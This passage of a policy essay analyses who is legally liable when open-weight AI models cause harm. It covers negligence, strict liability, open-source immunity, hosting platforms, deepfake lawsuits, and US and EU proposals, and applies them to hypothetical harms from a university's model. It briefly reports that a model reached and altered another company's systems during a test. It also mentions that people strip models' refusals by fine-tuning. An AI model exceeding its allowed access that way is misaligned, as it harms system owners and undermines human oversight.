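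If a criminal used the model, the releaser will argue that the criminal is responsible. Courts sometimes accept this, but the crime doesn't end the defendant's liability if the risk of such a crime is what made the conduct careless. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 case in which Florida's Supreme Court recognised that someone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. The comparison is reasonable for a model that can guide a novice through a biological attack, but far-fetched for one that writes clumsy phishing emails.

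The claimant must also show that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm. Suppose the university published its model without testing it. If tests would have found nothing worrying, the university would have published anyway, so its failure to test did not cause the harm. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil expects this requirement to defeat many claims against AI developers, and therefore favours strict liability.

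Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court accepted that causation can be inferred if an act was careless because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened. This is a good answer when everyone agrees which model was involved, but less helpful when the claimant can't show that the attacker used the defendant's model.

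Financial losses are hard to recover in the United States too. Choi explains that since the mid-1990s courts have mostly left software disputes to contract law, especially when nobody was physically injured, and software licences exclude nearly all liability.

### Choi's argument against open-source immunity

Giving a model away may be generous and benefit the public, but Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that neither is a reason to excuse carelessness. The common assumption that nobody can sue over free software relies, in Choi's view, on charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from claims by people they had injured.

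*Tainted Source Code* compares donated software with donated food and blood. Charities now owe the same care as anyone else, and lawmakers have granted only limited exceptions. Food donors are held to a lower standard than food sellers. They must either avoid gross negligence or act in good faith, depending on how one reads the statute. Blood banks must meet an ordinary or a professional standard of care, depending on the state. The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 limits the liability of individual volunteers, but not of the non-profits they serve. Choi concludes that people who donate code should also owe some form of care.

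Atkinson (2025) similarly argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open and proprietary generative AI should meet the same standards, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research. These are minority views. Choi cites a review of legal scholarship on software liability in which no article supported extending liability to open-source developers.

One reason for the majority view is that liability could reduce the supply of free software. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns of reforms that would "chill" the development of open models. The EU exempted non-commercial free software to avoid hampering innovation or research. Choi answers that there is now too much low-quality code and too few skilled people maintaining it, so discouraging careless contributors would be useful. This argument is more persuasive for small software packages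 than for the university's model, because a project that uses 410,000 chip-hours is rarely a casual one.

People also argue that anyone who accepts something for free should take it as it is. That is fair to a company that downloaded the model and read the licence, but not to a patient injured by the company's product, because the patient never agreed to any terms.

A better reply to Choi is that product builders can often prevent harm more easily than the university can. They know what the product is for, can filter requests and can stop selling it. Choi objects that builders can't realistically inspect all the free code they use, and weights are even harder to inspect than code. But a builder can test how the model behaves in its own product, whereas the university usually doesn't know the product exists.

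The comparison with food works better for some harms than others. A model that invents drug doses harms people who use it as intended, much as tainted food does, but a model that helps a blackmailer may have no defect.

Choi is right that releasing something for free should not, by itself, protect the releaser from a claim. But a university without immunity can still win the case, because the claimant has to prove that the university was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Choi would also protect academic sharing, for example on separate platforms reserved for research, but not the distribution of executable code. The university's public upload, which anyone can run, would probably not qualify.

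### Hosting platforms

A hosting company has a known address and probably has more money than the people who upload files to it. Under the Digital Services Act, the main EU law on online services, a platform that only stores other people's files is exempt from liability, but it can lose that exemption if it learns of illegal material and leaves it up.

The Product Liability Directive can also make an online marketplace liable for a defective product if it presents the product so that an average consumer would think it came from the marketplace itself or a trader under its control. A page that displays the university's name above a free download hardly fits that description. Even a marketplace that does fit it is liable only if it fails to name its own supplier or a responsible business in the EU within a month of the victim's request. But a platform that runs the model as a paid service under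 its own brand may be liable as a manufacturer.

Choi wants platforms in the United States to owe duties of their own, as blood banks do. They could check uploaders' identities and scan code for vulnerabilities, which would be more efficient than leaving victims to pursue individual contributors. But a federal law, Section 230, generally prevents claimants from treating an online service as the publisher of its users' content, and it is unclear whether this covers a file of weights. Scanning is also much less reliable for models than for code, because nobody can identify a model's dangerous abilities by reading its weights. A duty to investigate credible reports and remove files would be more realistic.

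### Suits over open image models

Victims of AI-made sexual images have mostly sued the people who made and shared them, according to Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court*. Users can also face criminal cases. ABC17 News' *San Francisco goes after websites that make AI deepfake nudes* reports that a juvenile court in Spain sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over fake nude images of schoolgirls, but the tool they had used was still easy to find online.

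In 2024 San Francisco sued the operators of 16 websites that made such images, accusing the sites in its complaint of exploiting open-source image models (San Francisco City Attorney, 2024). According to SFist's *SF City Attorney Sues the Websites That Are Cranking Out AI Deepfake* (2024), a deputy city attorney said that several had used Stable Diffusion and that older versions without the newer safeguards were still available. The city did not sue the developers of Stable Diffusion. A New Jersey teenager has also sued the company she says is behind ClothOff, an app that a classmate allegedly used to turn a beach photograph of her into a nude.

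Michigan Public (2026) reported in July that three teenage plaintiffs in Tennessee, in another case, had added Stability AI, a developer of open weights, to their class action. They allege that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on the company's image-generating tools. Their amended complaint, filed in federal court in California, also names xAI over its Grok app. According to their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, they allege that Stability AI trained its models on child sexual abuse material and released them without adequate safeguards. CyberScoop reports that they also accuse the company of weakening the protections in Stable Diffusion 2.0 after users complained.

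The allegation about training data has some independent support. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, cites a Stanford investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claims against Stability AI.

The plaintiffs' case is stronger because it concerns the developer's own decisions, such as what to train on and whether to relax a safeguard. If they complained only that the weights were public, Stability AI could more easily blame the app's maker and the perpetrator. The plaintiffs may also have to show which version of the model the app used, because the Munich group published version 1 on its own pages and Stability AI trained version 2. The law firm lists only xAI and Stability AI as defendants, not the researchers.

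Stability AI also faces claims over how it trained its models. Getty Images (2025) sued it in California in August 2025 over the use of Getty's pictures. In November, the High Court in London rejected most of a similar claim. These cases concern copyright owners, not people harmed by what others did with the weights.

### Three harms from the university's model

Suppose the university's free release was not commercial, and three people suffer harm in 2027. The products involved all came onto the market after the new directive began to apply.

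1. A company sells a program for writing medical notes that uses the university's model. The program leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, a doctor relies on the note, and the patient's injury costs €200,000.
2. A stranger fine-tunes the model to write blackmail threats and posts the new weights for free. A small firm sells an app based on them, and a customer uses it to torment a former partner, who needs psychiatric treatment.
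3. Somebody uses an open model to attack a hospital's computers. An operation is delayed and a patient is injured. The police never identify the attacker.

| Possible defendant | Medical notes | Blackmail app | Hospital attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of the model | Doctor or clinic, if careless | Customer: clearly liable, but may have no money | Attacker: liable, but unknown |
| Product builder | Strictly liable in the EU; the best defendant | App firm: good claim if it can pay | Possibly none |
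| Modifier | The notes company, if it did the fine-tuning | Stranger: fault claim, if anyone can identify them | Unknown, if there was one |
| Hosting platform | Unlikely | Possible if it ignored reports | Unlikely |
| University | Fault claim only | Weak fault claim | Fault claim; causation very hard to prove |
| Company laboratory, if it released the file commercially | Strictly liable in the EU if the model was defective | Uncertain, because the licence allowed the change | Fault claim; product claim doubtful |
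| Hospital | Only if it is the clinic | No | Possible if its security was careless |

In the first case, the patient should sue the notes company. Under the Directive, the patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but a court might presume the defect if it regards the missing allergy as an obvious malfunction. The doctor's carelessness would not reduce what the company owes the patient.

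The difference between the two releasers matters if the notes company is bankrupt. If the company laboratory had released the model and the error came from the model's weights, the patient could claim the whole €200,000 from the laboratory. If the university had released it, the patient would have to prove that the clinic or the university was careless. The claim against the university would be weak if it had documented the model's limits and never promoted it for medical use. The Directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims who can't recover from anyone, but does not require them to. An American patient could bring a product liability claim against the notes company, and would have the same difficulty with the university.

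In the blackmail case, the customer is the obvious defendant, followed by the app firm. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so the app can be defective even though it did what the firm built it to do. Psychiatric harm counts if it is medically recognised. An ordinary claim that the firm knowingly or carelessly helped the blackmailer may be simpler.

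The stranger is probably not a manufacturer under the Directive, because they gave the weights away. Gomes observes more generally that liability gives commercial actors an incentive to be careful but does not address non-commercial misuse. National fault law partly fills that gap, if someone can find the stranger. The university could have foreseen that people would remove the model's refusals. But a careful group would probably have published the model anyway, because many other open models can write a threatening message, and people can write one without a model.

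The hospital attack resembles earlier misuse of open models. Nobel and colleagues cite WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails that criminals built on the open model GPT-J. Suppose the police find the attacker's abandoned server with four open models on it, including the university's, and no record of which one helped. If each is equally likely, there is a 25 per cent chance that it was the university's, and American civil courts normally require more than 50 per cent. California's Supreme Court once let victims of the drug DES claim from manufacturers according to their market share. That works less well for AI models, because the pills were largely interchangeable, whereas one of the four models may have been much better at hacking than the others.

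If the evidence points to the university's model, the group's tests before release could help either side. A report that a modified copy was dangerous would support a negligence claim and, in the United States, possibly punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. But the hospital may also have been careless about security, and the patient's lawyer will probably start with that claim.

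## Proposed rules for dividing responsibility

Under current law, the patient injured in the hospital attack would probably get nothing from whoever released the model. Lawmakers, companies and scholars have proposed new rules on who compensates victims and who may stop a dangerous release. Most of the detailed proposals are American. In Europe, incidents with AI agents have revived calls for a liability law. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive.

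### How California dealt with modified models

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have made developers responsible for some of what other people did with their models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models and their derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

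Under SB 1047, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative unless the modifier had used more than about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at which point it could become a new model with its own developer. This threshold was 30 per cent of the smallest training run the bill covered, close to the European Commission's one-third test. The Commission's test determines who has to document a change, but under SB 1047 a stranger could have removed a model's refusals in an afternoon and the original developer would still have been responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent this. The drafters accepted that nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, and they limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

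Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI laboratories, attributes the bill's defeat to criticism that it would harm innovation.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but focuses on transparency. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report serious incidents to the state. The law contains no duty to prevent harm from derivatives. It mentions later fine-tuning mainly to count the computing a developer uses for it towards the threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the legislature gave up safety and liability provisions to pass the law, after lobbying by the technology industry.

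The university's model falls far outside the scope of both texts. Its 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP is about 1/139 of the threshold, and with the same training text the group would need a model with roughly 1.1 trillion parameters to reach that threshold. But other legislators now use SB 53 as a reference point. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the main duties in one federal draft, the Great American AI Act, largely mirror those in recent state laws.

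### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each person should answer for the choices they controlled. Developers would answer for testing and release, hosting platforms for checking files and showing where they came from, product builders for what their software can do without a person's approval, and users for deliberate misuse. Several may share the blame for one incident.

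Buytaert compares this with Drupal. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud. The Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws. It keeps a reported flaw private while volunteers prepare a fix, then tells site owners to upgrade. The comparison fits honest product builders, who will want a corrected model if they hear about it. It fits misuse less well, because a blackmailer has no reason to upgrade to a version that refuses to write threats.

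His other comparison is with drink-driving. Drivers face alcohol limits, carmakers have to meet safety standards, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. This example gives releasers only limited support, since the bar is liable for a crash that somebody else caused. However, the bar can see that the customer is drunk, while the university can't see who is downloading its file.

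Slater (2026) similarly argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that duties should reflect what a person knows and controls. His example is a Californian law of 2025 that required providers of operating systems to ask for users' ages and pass an age range on to applications. Apple or Microsoft can do that, but volunteer-run versions of Linux may have no central system of user accounts. Legislators then revised the law to exempt anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets people copy, change and redistribute it.

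The revision solved the volunteers' problem, but it judges control by the licence. A large company with millions of user accounts could apparently qualify by choosing the right licence. For AI models, a rule based on control would also have to depend on the releaser's circumstances, including whether it runs the model as a paid service.

This view has strong support in the industry. In the summer of 2026, after reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models, Nvidia organised an open letter that defended open weights and asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Slater counts more than 250 signatories besides Nvidia and Microsoft. Masnick, who writes for the website Techdirt, reports that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence became a news story, and that Anthropic did not sign. Many signatories have a commercial interest in the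 outcome, including Nvidia, which sells chips used to run these models.

The principle works well for cases like the medical notes, where the company that sold the program chose its purpose and could have tested it. But it doesn't define how much care each person owes. A releaser's control mostly ends at the upload, so the releaser's responsibility depends on what counts as a careless decision to publish. Buytaert would have governments block a release only if there is clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had met that standard, though he expected one to.

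A government could rarely prove that its restrictions would reduce the danger while developers in other countries keep publishing comparable models. The comparison with existing tools also has the usual weakness of marginal-risk tests, which is that the baseline rises with every release.

### Safe harbours and the research exemption

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. The best-known proposal for open weights, in Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), would protect AI laboratories from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal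 has little to do with liability to people injured by the models.

The argument for this proposal is that American laboratories publish open models too irregularly for businesses to plan around, so businesses use Chinese ones instead. The proposal would probably increase the number of open releases, and the evaluations would make them somewhat safer. It would not change who pays if one of the published models injured somebody. It would also do little for universities, which don't need an antitrust exemption.

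A legislature could instead create a safe harbour from *liability*, for example by protecting any releaser that tested modified copies of its model, published the results and described the model's limits. The university group could then tell in advance what it had to do, which it can't under negligence law. In their comments on a draft California policy report (2025), Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold call safe harbours that limit ordinary tort liability "a risky bet" under uncertainty. They think well-designed liability is compatible with innovation, and that insurance should complement liability, not replace it.

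Their warning is persuasive for AI testing. If legislators had written the conditions in early 2025, they might have asked for the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, which means little once someone can fine-tune the weights. A releaser that met this condition would have been immune from liability while researchers were showing why the condition was inadequate. An authority could update the list regularly, but it would need people who follow the research closely.

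Atkinson would accept a safe harbour only for bona fide non-commercial researchers who strictly comply with its conditions. Everyone else who publishes generative AI would have to meet the same standards as closed developers. He spent about a year and a half as a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models. He argues that people confuse open source with science, since a company may publish weights to win customers or improve its reputation, and that openness doesn't make it lawful to infringe copyright or privacy.

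Much of this is convincing, but most of the legal problems he discusses concern how developers obtain and use training data. Releasers choose their data, so it makes sense to judge them all alike. It is harder to apply "the same standards" to what strangers do with a model later. A closed developer that never looked for misuse would be careless, but an open-weight developer has no way to look. A court has to either excuse the open developer from that standard or treat publication itself as careless.

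The university would also be a hard case for the exemption. Its purpose was scientific and it earned nothing, but its licence lets companies use the model in products, and thousands do. If the exemption required a research-only licence, the university would have to choose between it and the AI Act's open-source exemption, which doesn't cover models released under such a licence.

### Five years of strict liability

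The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model law for legislatures to adopt. Its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), compares developing the most powerful models to blasting or storing explosives, activities for which people can be liable even if they were careful. Under the proposed law, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or that the model had a defect.

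The proposal is narrow. It covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and only catastrophic harm, which means at least one of the following within a single event or any 12-month period:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- serious injuries to 500 or more;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- property damage of $1 billion or more.

A company that publishes the weights of such a model would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any product or derivative based on it. If several frontier developers contributed, victims could claim the full amount from any of them, and the developers would divide the damages according to what each contributed. Ordinary software developers, start-ups, universities, product builders and users would be exempt from this liability, but existing claims for negligence or defective products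 would remain. Frontier developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to smaller companies.

The five-year limit is practical because open models improve so quickly that few attackers would choose one that old, and because a developer can estimate its exposure better if the risk ends on a known date. Victims of an attack in the sixth year would have to rely on ordinary law.

The word "foreseeable" makes liability for open models less strict than the comparison with explosives suggests. Developers would argue that they couldn't have foreseen a particular attack. They could hardly say they didn't expect someone to remove the model's refusals, so the dispute would be about what the model could do afterwards.

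Strict liability has two advantages. Courts would not have to decide how much testing is enough, which even specialists disagree about. And the developer, who knows most about the model, would have a reason to look for safety measures that no regulator has thought of. But victims would still have to prove which model the attacker used, so, as Ramakrishnan warned, a developer could reduce its risk of being held liable by publishing the weights. The institute's draft only partly addresses this, by stating that publication doesn't end the developer's liability.

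Another odd result of the list of exempt parties is that someone who makes a model more dangerous can face a lighter legal burden than its original developer. If a start-up fine-tuned a frontier model to make it better at hacking and published the modified version, victims could bring only an ordinary claim against the start-up, because it is not a frontier developer. The original developer would be strictly liable for the whole loss. The developer's strict liability does help victims, who need a defendant with money.

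Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a broader law in Congress, the CLAIM Act, under which third parties could more easily bring claims against AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### Government power to stop a release

Other American proposals deal with the release itself. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte put forward in July 2026. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), every frontier developer would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks. Developers that had higher revenues and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The largest would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether they were adequately controlling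 catastrophic risks.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. Such an order can work against a hosted model at any time, but against an open-weight model only before the weights are uploaded. A smaller frontier developer could publish its report on the same day as the weights, so the government might not learn of a danger until it was too late to act.

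The bill counts a model as frontier if its original training and any later "substantial modification" together exceed 10^26 FLOP. If a laboratory publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold. The company could then be the frontier developer, and the laboratory not, even though the company did only 18 per cent of the computing. Officials would have 180 days to define "substantial modification", and their definition would determine whether the company's training counts.

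The AI Kill Switch Act could be far more restrictive for open models. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would require the most advanced developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Nobody can do that to copies on other people's machines, so the requirement would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of those models unless it is limited to copies the developer controls, as in SB 1047.

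In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block releases, and overridden state AI laws. Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. It would let the government block a launch that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls this draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

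The SAFE AI Act is the most recent proposal. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, says the Act would include compulsory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Act would let states adopt stronger rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act would bar them from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks.

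Two objections to a law like this are that open-weight developers would need permission to publish and that they would be liable for versions other people had fine-tuned. Either would be serious for those developers, but the sponsors' announcement mentions neither. An emergency power lets a developer publish unless the government acts in time, whereas a licence requires it to wait for the government's agreement. One sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said that companies should show they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use", and that an outside body would check their work. Depending on the drafting, that could mean publishing an audited report or passing a compulsory test. A civil penalty punishes a developer for breaking its own duties and is paid to the government, so liability for someone else's version would need a separate provision, or a definition of the model wide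 enough to include modified copies.

### The gap in the voluntary review

The US government also has a voluntary programme for reviewing advanced models before release. In August, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) said that little was known about the programme but that it apparently left out open weights. MacCarthy objects that the risk doesn't depend on the developer's business model. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached and altered another company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. On his account, publishing the weights would exempt the newer version from a review that the older one needed.

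Reviewers can test modified copies of an open model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to find out what it can do without its safeguards. A review would therefore be useful despite opponents' objection that people can strip those safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy answers the objection by saying that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, but this is a weak answer because a company that runs its own model can notice the attempt and stop it.

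A review achieves little unless the government can keep a failed model off the market. MacCarthy would do this through hosting platforms and cloud companies, which the US can regulate. He compares the result to that of a gun ban, under which some people would still get guns, but far fewer. This could work reasonably well for the largest models, which need expensive servers, but hardly at all for the university's model, which fits on a memory stick and runs on an ordinary computer.

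### Free speech and export controls

In the United States, a rule that requires permission to publish may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are much more suspicious of rules that stop people from publishing than of rules that hold them responsible for the consequences. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech. They communicate research results, but they are also a working tool, and hardly anyone can learn anything by reading them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for that question to be settled.

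The Supreme Court's film censorship decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) suggests what such protections require. The censor had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get the matter before a judge promptly. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders meet some of these requirements, because they expire and the Secretary has to justify them at a hearing, but the developer has to ask for the hearing. A university that published weights with a paper would have a better free-speech argument than a company that sold access to a chatbot, but it is less likely to have the money to go to court.

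Liability rules avoid most of this difficulty because they apply after publication, so nobody needs an official's permission to publish. They can still discourage people from publishing, and a court might limit them too for that reason.

Export controls can restrict models without new legislation. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for all its customers worldwide. The operator of a public download page usually knows even less about its visitors than Anthropic knew about its customers, so a similar order for unpublished weights would in practice forbid their publication.

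Khawam argues that export controls can work only at the right points in the chain, since developers lose control once the weights are public. An order is effective while the weights are still only on the developer's machines. After release, the authorities can act only against things that can't be copied like files, such as data centres and chips. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would seem to rule out using export controls for that purpose.

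### Who would pay for the three harms

The table applies the proposals to the three harms from the university's model. "Present law" means that the proposal would not change the victim's position.

| Rule | Medical notes | Blackmail app | Hospital attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility follows control | Notes company, and the doctor if careless | Customer and app firm; stranger for the modification | Attacker, and the hospital if careless |
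| Antitrust safe harbour | Present law | Present law | Present law |
| Liability safe harbour, if the university met the conditions | Notes company or clinic; never the university | Customer, app firm or stranger; never the university | Attacker or hospital; never the university |
| Equal standards, with an exemption for research | Notes company; perhaps the university, if its release did not qualify as research | Customer, app firm or stranger; the university only if careless and not exempt | Attacker or hospital; the university only if careless and not exempt |
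| Five years of strict liability | Present law | Present law | Present law |
| Power to stop a release | Present law | Present law | Present law |

Half of the proposals change nothing, because they concern competition law or much larger models. The Future of Life Institute's draft would exclude the university on two grounds, the size of its model and its status. The research exemption makes the biggest difference in the medical case. If Europe abolished its special treatment of free software, as Atkinson's position implies it should, and the release did not count as research, the university might be strictly liable for the patient's €200,000 as the maker of a defective component. It could still argue that it never placed the model on the market.

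The rules differ much more for a larger model. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A stranger removes the model's refusals, and three years later an unknown attacker uses the modified copy to shut down hospitals across a country, killing 120 people.

Under the Future of Life Institute's draft, the company would owe the victims full compensation if they could show that the attacker had used its model and that such an attack was foreseeable. The stranger would owe nothing. If responsibility followed control, the company would pay only if it had tested the model badly or made an indefensible decision to publish it. Otherwise, the victims could seek compensation only from the stranger and the attacker. The FRONTIER Act might have prevented the release if somebody had recognised the danger beforehand. It allows fines of up to $10 million a day for defying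 an emergency order but creates no new compensation for the families.

### Where the proposals really disagree

A releaser's responsibility should vary with the type of harm. Supporters of control-based rules tend to assume that a releaser can do little about misuse, which is true of the blackmail app but less true of biological weapons. A model that can write a convincing letter can also write a threatening one. But *Deep Ignorance* showed that a developer can keep much of the dangerous knowledge about biological weapons out of a small model with little extra computation, and only the developer can do this before the weights spread. A single rule for all misuse would either make the university liable for threats it couldn't prevent or let a laboratory escape liability when it could have filtered its data but didn't.

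The proposals also assume different things about the people further down the chain. Buytaert's approach works best when the product builder has an office, customers and insurance. Strict liability is meant for cases where the person at fault has disappeared or cannot pay. But a company that gives its model away may not have a billion dollars either, and most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, against which an American or European judgment may be hard to enforce. Compulsory insurance would help pay damages if insurers were willing to cover a risk that nobody can measure well, but it would not affect developers outside the legislature's jurisdiction.

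The hardest loss to estimate is the research that would no longer happen. Atkinson opposes a general exemption but lists good scientific reasons for using open models. Researchers can repeat experiments, study a model's internal workings and, if the developer has also published the training data, check whether it included test questions.

Exempting universities from liability would protect them when they publish models, but they could still lose access to the models they study. Few academic groups can train a model near the frontier, so if liability persuades companies to stop publishing large models, universities will have few to study. *Position* suggests limiting the damage by requiring leading laboratories to release small "analog" models for research. These would help with questions that can be answered by studying a small model, but some abilities appear only in large ones, and those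 are often the abilities that safety researchers most need to examine.
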